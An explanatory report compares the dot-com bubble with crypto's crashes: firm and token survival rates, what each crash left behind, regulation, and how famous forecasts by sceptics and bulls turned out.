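The highest American inflation in 40 years provided a real test in 2022. Bitcoin behaved like a riskier version of the Nasdaq, falling by 64% that year while the Nasdaq fell by 33% and gold ended almost exactly where it had started. Part of bitcoin's fall came from crypto's own failures, such as Terra and FTX, but it had already fallen with technology shares early in the year, before either collapsed.

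The slump that began in October 2025 looks different from the one in 2022, because bitcoin fell with technology shares then but without them this time. Bitcoin touched about $60,000 in February 2026, less than half its record, and the next month Gutierrez and Ready described AI companies' share prices and profits as rising steadily together. Gold is useful partly because it moves separately from the stock market, but this helps savers only if the asset holds its value when shares do badly.

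The encryption scare of December 2026 showed another difference between gold and cryptocurrency. Gold can be stolen, but no mathematical discovery will let a thief take it from a vault, and its owners never have to agree on an upgrade to protect it.

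## What was left after each crash

Investors lost about $5 trillion in the dot-com crash, but some of the companies, cables and programmers remained. Tim O'Reilly complained in 2021 that crypto investment was producing little of lasting use. The crypto crashes since then have left more behind than he could see at the time, though much of it is useful mainly outside crypto.

### How many dot-coms survived

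*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) found that about half of dot-com start-ups lasted five years. People asked to guess the failure rate usually say around 90%, according to an article excerpted by CIO Index.

One study used business plans sent to a single venture capital fund in the American Northeast. Most lists of dot-coms leave out start-ups that never raised money or went public, but 59% of the firms in this sample had no recorded private funding.

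Goldfarb and colleagues started with 1,142 proposals. They dropped 139 businesses that would not have earned their money from the internet, 205 that never had a website with something to sell, and 10 with missing data. Of the remaining 788 firms, 48% survived to 2004, meaning that the firm or its acquirer still offered the service in the original proposal.

The result holds up fairly well under stricter definitions. Other companies had bought 57 of the 376 survivors, perhaps cheaply in some cases, and without them the survival rate is about 40%. Counting the 205 firms that never launched as failures instead gives 38%. Goldfarb and colleagues were also strict in places, treating a firm as closed if its website still worked but nobody had updated it for years.

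They then compared the dot-coms with older industries when those were new:

| Industry | Period | Firms leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-coms | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tires | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tires | 1921 | 30% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 6% |

Dot-coms failed at about the usual rate for a young industry. In a 2006 release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, Kirsch suggested that there may have been too few dot-coms. Investors believed that an internet company had to "get big fast" to shut out its rivals, so they put large sums into a few firms. Other founders may have assumed they were too late. Yet firms that raised more money were no more likely to survive. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts the online grocer Webvan, which rushed to be first and failed, with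 FreshDirect, which grew slowly in New York and lasted.

Firms' survival did little for many investors. In the same sample, 138 firms raised at least $3 million each, for a total of $2.92 billion. By the time of the study, 69 had closed, and the owners of another 17 had cashed out at an average firm value of $72.6 million. Investors in those 86 firms lost 44.5% a year. The other 52 were still private, and their value was unknown.

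How dot-coms fared depended heavily on when they were funded. Hendershott, cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, found that each dollar of venture capital put into dot-coms from 1995 to 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, almost entirely because of a few investments made by 1997. An early count in Datamation found that 22% of companies first funded in 1999 had already closed, compared with 15% of those first funded in the previous seven years.

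### How many tokens died

The equivalent figures for crypto look far worse. In *Dead Coins*, an article for CoinGecko, Lee counted 2,584 tokens that died in 2021, about 1.4 million in 2024 and 11.6 million in 2025. Lee puts the overall failure rate at 53.2%, but that percentage is unreliable because the yearly counts add up to 13.4 million, about two-thirds of the nearly 20.2 million tokens Lee reports.

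A token counts as dead if it traded at least once on the exchanges that CoinGecko's GeckoTerminal service tracks and no longer trades actively, even if it never had a product, staff or website. Most of the recent ones are meme coins, tokens that people create around a joke or a celebrity and buy in the hope of a quick profit. Since January 2024, a site called pump.fun has let anyone make one in minutes.

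Lee counts pump.fun tokens only if they "graduated", meaning enough people bought them to move them to an ordinary exchange. Only about one in a hundred graduates, so the full number of dead tokens is much larger. Lee blames many of the deaths in late 2025 on the market turmoil after 10 October, when falling prices wiped out $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money in a day.

These counts mostly reflect how little it costs to make a token, so they are closer to a count of abandoned web pages than to the dot-com study, which left out any firm that had nothing to sell. An older CoinGecko count, from January 2024, is a somewhat better match because it covers only the 24,000 or so tokens that had qualified for a listing on its main site since 2014. About 14,000 of them, or 58%, had died. That is worse than the dot-coms' record, though not vastly so, and it fits Benedetti and Kostovetsky's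 finding that many ICO projects went silent within months.

Trading is also weak evidence that a crypto project has users. A dot-com that ran out of cash had to close, but a blockchain project that raised a large sum in advance can carry on for years without users. Roberts (2024) wrote that some dead blockchains held billions of dollars, and that a publicist had nearly stopped taking crypto clients because failed projects kept paying for help to look successful.

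### Amazon, Pets.com, Ethereum and EOS

Amazon's shares closed at about $107 in December 1999 and $6 in September 2001, a fall of 94%. The company made its first annual profit in 2003. One share from 1999 became 20 when Amazon split its stock in 2022, and at the end of 2025 those 20 were worth about $4,600. Someone who bought at the 1999 peak and held until then had 43 times their money, a return of about 16% a year.

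Pets.com sold its shares at $11 in February 2000. They were worth 19 cents when it announced its closure that November. The rival chain PetSmart bought its web address, and in 2017 it also bought Chewy, an online pet shop that now sells more than $11 billion of goods a year. Selling pet supplies online eventually worked, but Pets.com's shareholders gained nothing from that.

Ethereum's founders sold its coin, ether, for about 31 cents in 2014. Ether reached about $1,400 in January 2018 and fell to $84 that December, also a drop of 94%. It set its latest record, about $4,950, in August 2025. On 3 December 2026 the price ticker above Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) showed $1,559, and the whole market fell further over the next two days. Someone who bought at the January 2018 peak had roughly broken even after almost nine years.

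Amazon's shares had done no better at that stage. Nine years after their December 1999 peak, they cost about half as much. But Amazon's profits were growing, and reached $645 million in 2008. Ether's network is busy, and carried more stablecoins than any other blockchain in 2025, but the fees from it are small.

The largest ICO was for EOS, a blockchain that was meant to be faster than Ethereum. The company behind it, Block.one, raised about $4.1 billion from 2017 to 2018 by selling 900 million tokens at an average of about $4.50 each. The tokens reached about $22 in April 2018. In 2021 the head of the foundation that had taken over the network called EOS a failure. The network changed its name to Vaulta in 2025, and late that year its token cost less than 50 cents, at least 97% below the peak.

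Unlike Pets.com, EOS never closed, and its creator, Block.one, did well. The company put much of its wealth into Bullish, a crypto exchange that listed its shares in New York in August 2025. People who bought EOS tokens had no claim on any of it. In 2019, the SEC had fined Block.one $24 million, about 0.6% of what it had raised, for selling the tokens without registering them.

### Fiber-optic cable

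Telecom companies left the clearest physical legacy of the dot-com boom. Between 1996 and 2001 they laid about 80 million miles of optical fiber in the United States, counting each strand in a cable separately. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber, so it made sense to bury many more strands than anyone needed yet. But dozens of companies did this along the same routes, and many believed the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

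Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own signal, which multiplied the capacity of every fiber in the ground. Around 3% to 5% of long-distance fiber was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002.

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a network across the Atlantic and Pacific that linked 27 countries. Its market value peaked at more than $40 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, owing about $12 billion, and a Singaporean state-owned company later bought a 61.5% stake for $250 million. The new owners didn't have to earn back what the cables had cost to lay, so they could sell capacity for much less.

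Google bought unused fiber cheaply to link its data centers. Cheap capacity also helped YouTube offer free video from 2005 and Indian companies answer calls and write software for American clients. The fiber was only part of the reason, because homes also needed fast last-mile connections, which cable and telephone companies mostly built separately.

### Mining machines and power sites

A bitcoin miner who leaves the business can only sell the machines to another miner or scrap them. About every two weeks, the software resets the difficulty of mining to match the computing power on the network. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reported that by late July 2026 the difficulty had fallen 19.9% from its November 2025 peak, the third-deepest fall since specialized chips took over. It fell because owners had switched many machines off.

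Bitcoin mining sites are worth more than the machines in them. A large mine has land, transformers and a connection to the power grid, which can take years to get, and AI companies need all three. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) reports that listed miners were redirecting to AI much of the power they had withdrawn from bitcoin, and that their AI-related revenue rose 52% in one quarter.

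Core Scientific's conversion put its space and power to new use, but the company lost some of its investment in mining. It went bankrupt in December 2022, after bitcoin's price fell, and came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned $77.5 million from renting space and power to other companies' computers, up from $8.6 million a year earlier, while income from its own mining fell from $67.2 million to $30.1 million (The Block's *Core Scientific shares slip after bitcoin miner swings to Q1 net loss*). Batycka's *Core Scientific dumps bitcoin to fund AI shift* reports that the company also wrote off $266.5 million of mining assets and that it sold 2,385 bitcoins to help pay for the change.

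Converting a mine for AI is expensive because many mines are little more than sheds with fans, while AI chips need better cooling, backup power and fast links between machines. In July 2025 an analyst told Fortune (2025) that companies like Google and Amazon might doubt whether miners could make the change. By November, Amazon had agreed to lease capacity from the miner Cipher for $5.5 billion over 15 years, and Microsoft had signed a $9.7 billion contract with another miner, IREN. By mid-2026 Hut 8 had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. Other miners stayed with bitcoin, and Riot, Bitdeer and MARA all added mining power in early 2026 (TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026)).

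Graphics cards are a better parallel to spare fiber because the cards that mine some coins can also do other work. CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a company that mined ether on graphics cards. After the 2018 crash, its founders bought cards cheaply from struggling miners and rented them out for film effects and AI. It went public in March 2025, valued at about $23 billion. By then it ran mostly on new Nvidia chips, so its main benefits from crypto were experience in running warehouses full of chips and an early start.

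In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, which had been bankrupt less than two years earlier, for about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October.

O'Reilly asked what crypto money was building in the ordinary economy, and power sites are now a good answer. But they don't support the claim that crypto is repeating the internet's history. The fiber left over from the dot-com crash went on to carry internet traffic, whereas a converted mine no longer supports a blockchain.

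### New laws and new funds

Congress answered the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Only three members of the House voted against it, and no senators did. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying false ones. It also set up a board to inspect auditors and stopped accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

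Critics blamed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 for keeping small companies off the stock market. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies put the average cost of its rules on internal controls at more than $2 million a year. But the market for new shares had dried up well before it passed. Goldfarb and colleagues counted 44 internet-related IPOs in the third quarter of 1999 and none in the last quarter of 2000. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed the research in 2014 and concluded that financial reporting had improved since 2002, but that it was hard to prove the law was the reason.

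In January 2024 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges, after a court ruled that it had no good reason to keep refusing them. The funds spare investors the trouble of guarding a private key, but they don't make bitcoin itself safer. They also make it easier to buy and sell, which adds to what Quinn and Turner call marketability, one of their three conditions for a bubble.

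The GENIUS Act of July 2025 is more like Sarbanes-Oxley. Stablecoin issuers must publish their reserves every month, and their chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the figures. Those who knowingly certify false figures face the penalties Sarbanes-Oxley created. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserves. A coin like TerraUSD, which had no proper reserves, could not meet these rules. The law takes full effect by 18 January 2027.

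No similar federal law yet addresses the failure of FTX, an exchange that spent its customers' deposits. The Clarity Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of it. Supporters said the bill's custody rules would protect customers' money, while opponents thought it was too lenient on the industry. A motion to take it up failed 49–50 in the Senate on 15 September 2026, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026)). Crypto rules therefore still change depending on who controls the White House (NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026)).

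Japan learned from the 2014 collapse of Mt. Gox, a cryptocurrency exchange in Tokyo. It began licensing exchanges and made them keep customers' assets separate from their own. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its Japanese branch still had its customers' money, and they could start withdrawing it in February 2023. Most other FTX customers waited at least two years.

### Software and trained people

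Dot-com companies created a good deal of software that outlived them. Netscape's programmers wrote the first version of the encryption that protects online shopping. They also wrote JavaScript, which still runs on nearly every web page. In 1998 the company published its browser's code, which volunteers and a nonprofit turned into Firefox. PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002, trained people who later founded YouTube, LinkedIn and Yelp.

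The boom's effect on workers was less positive. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray found that skilled French workers who started in technology during the late 1990s earned about 5% more than similar workers at first but about 6% less 15 years later, probably because their skills went out of date. In the United States, the number of new computer science majors halved between 2000 and 2007.

Crypto's most valuable technical legacy is probably in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described the idea in the 1980s, but for decades the proofs were too slow for most practical purposes.

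Blockchains gave people a strong reason to speed up cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done correctly. Thousands of computers normally repeat every calculation on a blockchain. With a proof, one computer can process 10,000 payments and publish a few hundred bytes that the others check in milliseconds. Zcash, a coin that hides its users' payments, put such proofs into wide use in 2016. Crypto companies and the Ethereum Foundation then paid for years of research, including ways to avoid a secret setup step that could let insiders forge proofs.

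Universities did much of the early work on zero-knowledge proofs, so the crypto industry can take credit for the money and engineering but not the idea. Google now uses these proofs for age checks in its phone wallet, but its system came out of academic research that didn't depend on a blockchain. Some popular proofs rely on elliptic curves and would need replacing if the fears of December 2026 turned out to be right, while others use only hashing.

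Zero-knowledge proofs are a real contribution to computer science, but so far they are a specialist tool, whereas JavaScript and web encryption reached hundreds of millions of people within about a decade.

### What the crashes cost

The dot-com crash did far more economic damage. The $5 trillion loss was about half of America's annual output at the time. The United States was in recession from March to November 2001. Output barely fell, but employers kept cutting jobs well after the recession ended. Unemployment rose from 4.3% in March 2001 to 6.3% in June 2003. The San Jose area, at the center of Silicon Valley, lost about a sixth of its jobs. The September 2001 attacks and a general slump in business investment also contributed to the downturn.

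Crypto's total value fell by about $2.7 trillion, or about 9% of annual American output, between October 2025 and 5 December 2026, a loss spread among owners around the world. The 2022 crash was about the same size relative to the economy, and American unemployment ended that year at 3.5%. The clearest damage outside crypto came in March 2023, when Silvergate, a bank that served crypto companies, closed after its customers withdrew their deposits. Signature Bank, which also had many crypto clients, failed days later, in large part because of panic over Silicon Valley Bank. This limited damage supports Quinn's view that crypto's ties to the rest of the economy were too weak to cause a crisis, though those ties have grown since 2024.

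Lost market value is a poor measure of waste, because much of what a late buyer loses is what an earlier holder gained. The waste is in the labor, materials and electricity that could have gone to something else. Telecom companies overspent on fiber, but the fiber stayed in the ground and people eventually used it. Miners earn about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, worth about $7.6 billion at the price of 6 December 2026, and they spend most of that on machines and power. That spending protects the network only while it continues, so miners have to repeat it every year.

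## How the sceptics' and the bulls' forecasts turned out

Supporters of crypto often quote people who dismissed the internet in the 1990s, and critics quote people who expected internet shares to keep rising. To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what the forecaster expected, how much of it had to happen, and by when. Many of the most quoted forecasts lack at least one of these.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | About | Deadline | Result |
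|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford Stoll, astronomer, February 1995 | Online shopping and online news won't catch on | Technology | None | Wrong. 16.9% of US retail sales were online in early 2026 |
| Bob Metcalfe, network engineer, December 1995 | The internet will collapse | Technology | End of 1996 | Wrong. The largest outage was 12% of his threshold |
| Alan Greenspan, Federal Reserve chairman, December 1996 | Asked whether share prices were too high | Price | None | The Nasdaq almost quadrupled, then fell below its December 1996 level in 2002 |
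| Paul Krugman, June 1998 | Internet growth will slow drastically, and its economic impact will be no greater than the fax machine's | Technology | 2005 | Wrong on growth, disputed on impact |
| Henry Blodget, stock analyst, December 1998 | Amazon's shares will reach $400 | Price | 12 months | Right within three weeks, but down to the equivalent of $36 in 2001 |
| James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, October 1999 | The Dow Jones index will reach 36,000 | Price | 3 to 5 years | Wrong. It was about 10,000 in October 2004 and reached 36,000 in 2021 |
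| Warren Buffett, investor, November 1999 | American shares will return about 6% a year | Price | 17 years | Fairly close. They returned about 4.7% |
| Robert Shiller, March 2000 | Shares will do poorly | Price | 10 to 20 years | Right. They lost money over 10 years and returned under 5% a year over 20 |
| Warren Buffett, January 2018 | Cryptocurrencies will come to a bad end | Price | None | Not settled. Bitcoin is at three times its price then |
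| PlanB, bitcoin analyst, April 2020 | Bitcoin will be worth about $288,000 | Price | 2020–24 | Wrong. Its highest price was about $73,700 |
| Two European Central Bank officials, November 2022 | Bitcoin is on the road to irrelevance | Both | None | Not settled. The price rose sevenfold by October 2025 |
| Balaji Srinivasan, investor, March 2023 | Bitcoin will reach $1 million | Price | 90 days | Wrong. It was about $26,500 |
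| Standard Chartered and Bernstein, 2024–25 | Bitcoin will reach $200,000 | Price | End of 2025 | Wrong. It ended the year at about $87,500 |
| Standard Chartered, December 2025 | Bitcoin will reach $150,000 | Price | End of 2026 | About $46,000 on 6 December 2026 |

The table can't show how often sceptics or bulls are right in general, because it lists famous forecasts, and people remember the ones that were badly wrong.

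### Doubts about the internet itself

Clifford Stoll had been online for two decades when *Newsweek* published his essay "The Internet? Bah!" on 27 February 1995. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books over the internet, and Amazon began selling them within months. A 2015 post on The 1995 Blog collects other claims from a book he published in 1995. He didn't think telephones would merge with computers, and he expected video on demand to "remain a dream". He was partly right that time online would isolate people from one another.

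Stoll argued against online shopping because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. The first objection was reasonable in early 1995, but engineers could solve the payment problem, and Netscape was already working on encryption for its browser. Stoll later called the essay "my 1995 howler", according to Houston Press.

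Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard and founded 3Com, predicted in a December 1995 column for the trade paper *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, in the wording Elon University records. He expected the internet to break but did not think it was useless. His prediction was vague. Network World's *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997) pointed out that the internet is a collection of separate service providers, so one could fail badly without the whole internet collapsing.

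Metcalfe made his forecast testable with a unit he called the gigalapse, a billion hours of lost use in one outage. With 40 million people online, a gigalapse would have meant cutting everyone off for 25 hours. The largest outage of 1996, at AOL in August, came to 118 million lost hours. In April 1997 he ate the column containing his forecast in front of about 1,000 people. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network engineers he had been wrong, though he still thought service providers needed to cooperate more.

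Another Metcalfe forecast kept by Elon University, from December 1995, predicted that investors would suddenly notice internet losses in January 1996 and would find no "greater fools" to cover them. He was wrong about the network, but investors did lose patience with loss-making companies in 2000, four years later than he had predicted.

### The fax-machine quotation

Crypto's supporters quote Paul Krugman's forecast most often. In June 1998 he wrote that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's. He was wrong about growth, since the number of internet users almost doubled between 2000 and 2003.

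BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* argues that the second half of Krugman's forecast is more interesting. American output per hour grew by about 3% a year from 1996 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, and economists credit computers and networks with much of that. Growth then slowed to its old rate. So Krugman was wrong by his own deadline, but people who expected a lasting boom were wrong too. Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting his mistake about productivity. He has also admitted that he was wrong to predict, in a piece he doesn't remember writing, that the internet would peter out, but he still thinks its economic effects were disappointing.

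Krugman's article *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* appeared in the technology magazine *The Red Herring*. Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014) notes that it opened with an earlier writer's failed forecasts for the year 2000. Krugman then made several forecasts of his own. Most failed, according to Econlib (2010), but raw material prices did rise, as he had expected.

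When Krugman criticized bitcoin in 2013, people tried to discredit him by passing around his old line comparing the internet to the fax machine. Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People* objected that being wrong once doesn't make someone wrong about everything. Judging people by one wrong forecast would also discredit Marc Andreessen, who was right about the web but expected shops and migrants to adopt bitcoin. A fair record would include all of a person's forecasts on similar questions, but hardly anyone has compiled one for the people in this argument.

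In an early email discussion of the quotation, in May 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also confused the technology with its price. He objected that the stock market value of Cisco, which made network equipment, must exceed that of the entire fax industry. Robin Hanson (2000), an economist, replied that Krugman was allowing himself some hyperbole. Bostrom was right about the internet, but Cisco's market value was poor evidence for his view. Its shares lost more than 80% over the next two and a half years, although its sales were about $18.9 billion in both its 2000 and 2002 financial years.

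### Doubts about the price of shares

Alan Greenspan gave the best-known warning on 5 December 1996. In a speech called *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. He gave no price level or date, though people often remember the speech as a forecast. Tokyo's stock market, which was open at the time, fell 3%.

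The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 on the day of the speech. It almost quadrupled by March 2000 and did not fall back below 1,300 until the summer of 2002. Someone who sold that day had to wait five and a half years to buy the shares back for less.

Few professional investors can wait that long. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, once one of the largest hedge funds in the world, avoided technology shares in the late 1990s. Its investors withdrew billions of dollars, and on 30 March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq's peak, Robertson announced that the fund would close.

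Robert Shiller warned about high share prices twice, first too early and then on time. Two days before Greenspan's speech, he and John Campbell told the Federal Reserve that share prices were very high compared with companies' past earnings. They published an estimate that the American market would lose about 40% of its value after inflation over the next ten years, but it gained about 46% between January 1997 and January 2007. Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, and warned of poor returns over the next ten or twenty years. An investor in large American companies lost about 6% in the following decade, even with dividends reinvested. Shiller made much the same argument both times, and the main difference was the starting date.

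Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, said in *Fortune* in November 1999 that American shares would probably return about 6% a year over the next 17 years. They returned about 4.7%, so he was slightly too optimistic. But a survey he cited found that investors with less than five years' experience expected 22.6% a year over the next decade. He could doubt the shares without doubting the internet because, as he pointed out, cars and airplanes had transformed America while most of the companies that made or flew them had been bad investments.

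### The bulls of 1998 and 1999

Henry Blodget, then a little-known analyst at CIBC Oppenheimer, predicted on 16 December 1998 that Amazon's shares would rise from about $243 to $400 within a year. They passed $400 in about three weeks, after allowing for a share split. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, thought they were worth about $50.

Cohen turned out to be right as well. Amazon's shares fell to about $6 in September 2001, equivalent to $36 for a share bought when the two men made their forecasts. But Cohen hadn't said when the price would fall to his valuation, and Merrill Lynch soon hired Blodget to replace him. Someone who followed Cohen's advice and never bought the shares would also have missed one of the best investments of the next 25 years.

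*Dow 36,000*, by James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, came out in October 1999, when the Dow Jones, an index of 30 large American companies, stood at about 10,300. Glassman and Hassett argued that shares were no riskier than government bonds for patient investors, who should therefore accept lower returns and pay much higher prices. They thought the index could reach 36,000 in three to five years, which would have required growth of 28% to 52% a year. The index took 22 years to reach that level.

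Blodget forecast prices, as did Glassman and Hassett. Bulls who made predictions only about the technology did much better. For example, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab predicted that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, which Stoll mocked.

### Crypto's critics, sorted the same way

Sceptics who doubted the dot-com technology were wrong, while those who doubted the prices were right but often years early. So far, crypto's critics have been mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about the price, at least on bitcoin.

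The technology sceptics' forecasts have held up better than Stoll's. By 2006, eleven years after his essay, Americans were spending more than $100 billion a year online. Almost thirteen years after Andreessen's 2014 essay, about 2% of American adults a year pay for anything with crypto. Sceptics who said that bitcoin would not soon become everyday money have been right so far. The broader claim that blockchains have no legitimate use is wrong, because people use stablecoins to save in dollars and send money abroad. Nobody can score forecasts about whether blockchains will ever matter as much as the internet, because those forecasts have no deadline.

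The price sceptics have done worse. Buffett called bitcoin a mirage in March 2014, when it cost about $630. In January 2018, with the price at about $15,000, he told CNBC that cryptocurrencies would almost certainly come to a bad end, but that he didn't know when. This forecast can be scored only because he added that he would gladly buy a five-year put on every one of them. A put is a contract that pays out if the price falls below a set level.

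Buffett was wrong about bitcoin, the most successful coin, but right about many others. If those puts had been set at that day's prices and paid only at the end, the one on bitcoin would have expired worthless, because its price had risen to about $17,400 by January 2023. Many of the others would have paid well. XRP, one of the largest coins in early 2018, had fallen from about $2 to about 35 cents.

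On 30 November 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed, the European Central Bank published a blog post called "Bitcoin's last stand". ECB officials Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf wrote that bitcoin's apparent stability was probably an artificial last gasp before the "road to irrelevance". Bitcoin then cost about $17,000. They set no date and didn't define irrelevance. In the ordinary sense of the word, bitcoin has not become irrelevant in the four years since. American funds now hold it, and its price is 2.7 times as high.

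Bindseil and Schaaf repeated the argument in February 2024 and put bitcoin's fair value at zero. The price was then about $51,000, higher than on 6 December 2026. Their first post therefore looks bad and their second looks good, although they made almost the same argument in both. The same thing happened to Shiller, which is a reason to distrust any verdict that depends on the price on one day.

### Targets for the end of the year

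Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the exchange Coinbase and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the clearest bullish forecast. On 17 March 2023, during the American bank failures, he bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days because the dollar would collapse. Bitcoin was then trading at about $26,000. He conceded early, in May, and split $1.5 million among the person who took the bet, bitcoin developers and a charity. He said he had spent the money to draw attention to the danger of inflation.

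Banks and brokers usually avoid such embarrassments by changing their targets. Standard Chartered once expected bitcoin to reach $300,000 by the end of 2026. It cut this target to $150,000 in December 2025 and to $100,000 in February 2026. *Standard Chartered Halved Its Bitcoin Price Target* (Daodu, 2026) reports a further cut to $60,000 on 4 December. Bitcoin would still have to rise about 30% in less than four weeks to reach that. On 1 December the bank had said that bitcoin was close to its low, and two days later the price was below $54,000.

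Citigroup started 2026 with a Bitcoin target of $143,000, cut it to $112,000 and then to $82,000, and raised it to $113,000 after the price recovered, according to *Citi, Standard Chartered and Bernstein All Cut Their Bitcoin Targets in 2026* (Daodu, 2026). Investors learn little more from a target that follows the price up and down than from the price itself. The fair way to judge a forecaster is by the first target for a given date, since the last may have been set only weeks before that date.

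Bearish forecasts can also be judged too early. The analysis firm 10x Research had forecast a fall in bitcoin to $46,000. On 7 October, when bitcoin was near $86,000, Daodu judged the forecast a failure because the price had never gone below $57,000 (*10x Research Forecast Bitcoin Could Fall to $46,000, but What Really Happened?*, 2026). Bitcoin closed at $43,042 on 5 December.

Traders who relied on the four-year cycle correctly expected bitcoin to peak about 18 months after the 2024 halving and then slump. They did better than Standard Chartered and Bernstein, which had both dismissed the cycle in December 2025 because they thought buying by large investors had replaced it. This is only one success, though, and the pattern rests on very few cases.

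### The price models that broke

Many long-term holders rely on formulas that give bitcoin a "correct" price for any date. The best known is stock-to-flow, which an anonymous Dutch investor called PlanB published in 2019. The stock is the number of coins that exist and the flow is the number that miners add in a year. Gold has a high ratio of stock to flow, and PlanB thought this scarcity gave it its value. His formula was

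value of all bitcoins = *e*^14.6 × (stock ÷ flow)^3.3

Each halving roughly doubles the ratio, which multiplies the estimated value by about 10. With 20.12 million coins and 164,000 new ones a year, the ratio is now about 122, and the formula gives roughly $850,000 per coin. After the 2028 halving, it would put the value of all bitcoins at around $170 trillion, well above the world's annual output. The formula also ignores demand. The supply schedule has been fixed in bitcoin's software since 2009, so investors have known about every halving in advance.

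PlanB's revised version of April 2020 gave the $288,000 estimate in the table. In June 2021 he also published a separate model's minimum prices for each month from August to December. Bitcoin ended August and September just above his minimums, which won him a large following. But his minimums for November and December were $98,000 and $135,000, and bitcoin ended those months at about $57,000 and $46,000.

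The power law, which the physicist Giovanni Santostasi proposed, uses only bitcoin's age:

log(price) = *a* + *b* × log(days since January 2009)

Published estimates of *b* are about 5.8, so the price should rise by about 74% each time bitcoin's age increases by 10%. A 10% increase in age took about five weeks when bitcoin was a year old and now takes about 21 months, so growth slows over time under the formula. Perly Charts' *Long-term power law chart* put the trend price for 26 October 2026 at about $141,000, while the actual price was $80,100.

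On 27 November 2026, before the encryption scare began, bitcoin cost about $59,600. 中财网's *四大图表警示：比特币熊市周期或已彻底改变* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, found that this was 69% below the power-law value and below the model's supposed floor. The price was also in the bottom band of the rainbow chart, which sorts prices into colored bands around a growth curve, and 58% to 85% below what several popular models had given for 2026. About 950 days after the 2024 halving, bitcoin was cheaper than on the day of the halving. If it had repeated its path after the 2020 halving, it would have cost about $140,000.

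A 69% shortfall implies a power-law value of about $192,000, a third more than Perly's figure a month earlier. Fitting the same formula to slightly different data gives different values, so the price can be inconsistent with one version but not another.

These models had also failed before. According to allcom.se's *Rainbows, Log Charts, and S2F* (2022), by August 2022 bitcoin's price had been below the power law's lower band for 86 days, and the rainbow chart and stock-to-flow had failed. The models became popular again when bitcoin recovered. Anyone can redraw the line to include the latest crash, and the new version will appear to have predicted it. The chart site LookIntoBitcoin warns that the power law can give investors false confidence.

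EconoTimes' *PlanB Says Bitcoin’s Four-Year Cycle Remains Intact Below Key Benchmarks* reports that on 6 December PlanB said the four-year cycle remained intact and the mood resembled earlier slumps. He may be right, but the cycle theory predicts only a boom and a slump every four years or so, without specifying their size. That makes it harder to test than his 2019 formula, which was specific enough to be proved wrong.

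### Who stood to gain

Most of the bulls had money at stake. Srinivasan owned bitcoin, and Standard Chartered sells crypto trading and storage to large investors. The sceptics had interests too. The European Central Bank issues a competing currency and is preparing a digital version of it. Stoll and Shiller had books to sell, as did the bulls Glassman and Hassett. People with something to sell made both good and bad forecasts, so an interest is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

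Blodget's case was worse because his public and private opinions differed. After he moved to Merrill Lynch, which earned fees from the internet companies he rated, he recommended shares that he disparaged in emails to colleagues. In 2003 he paid $4 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry to settle regulators' charges, without admitting or denying them. The charges concerned those ratings, not his Amazon forecast, which had come true.

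## What a past bubble can tell a forecaster

A forecast for crypto is better based on how many technologies came into wide use after a bubble, which is called a base rate, than on the dot-com case alone. The internet succeeded even though internet shares crashed, so crypto, which has also crashed, may succeed too, but that is only one precedent. Nobody has a complete list of technologies that had bubbles, but researchers have counted some of them.

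### Bubbles around major innovations

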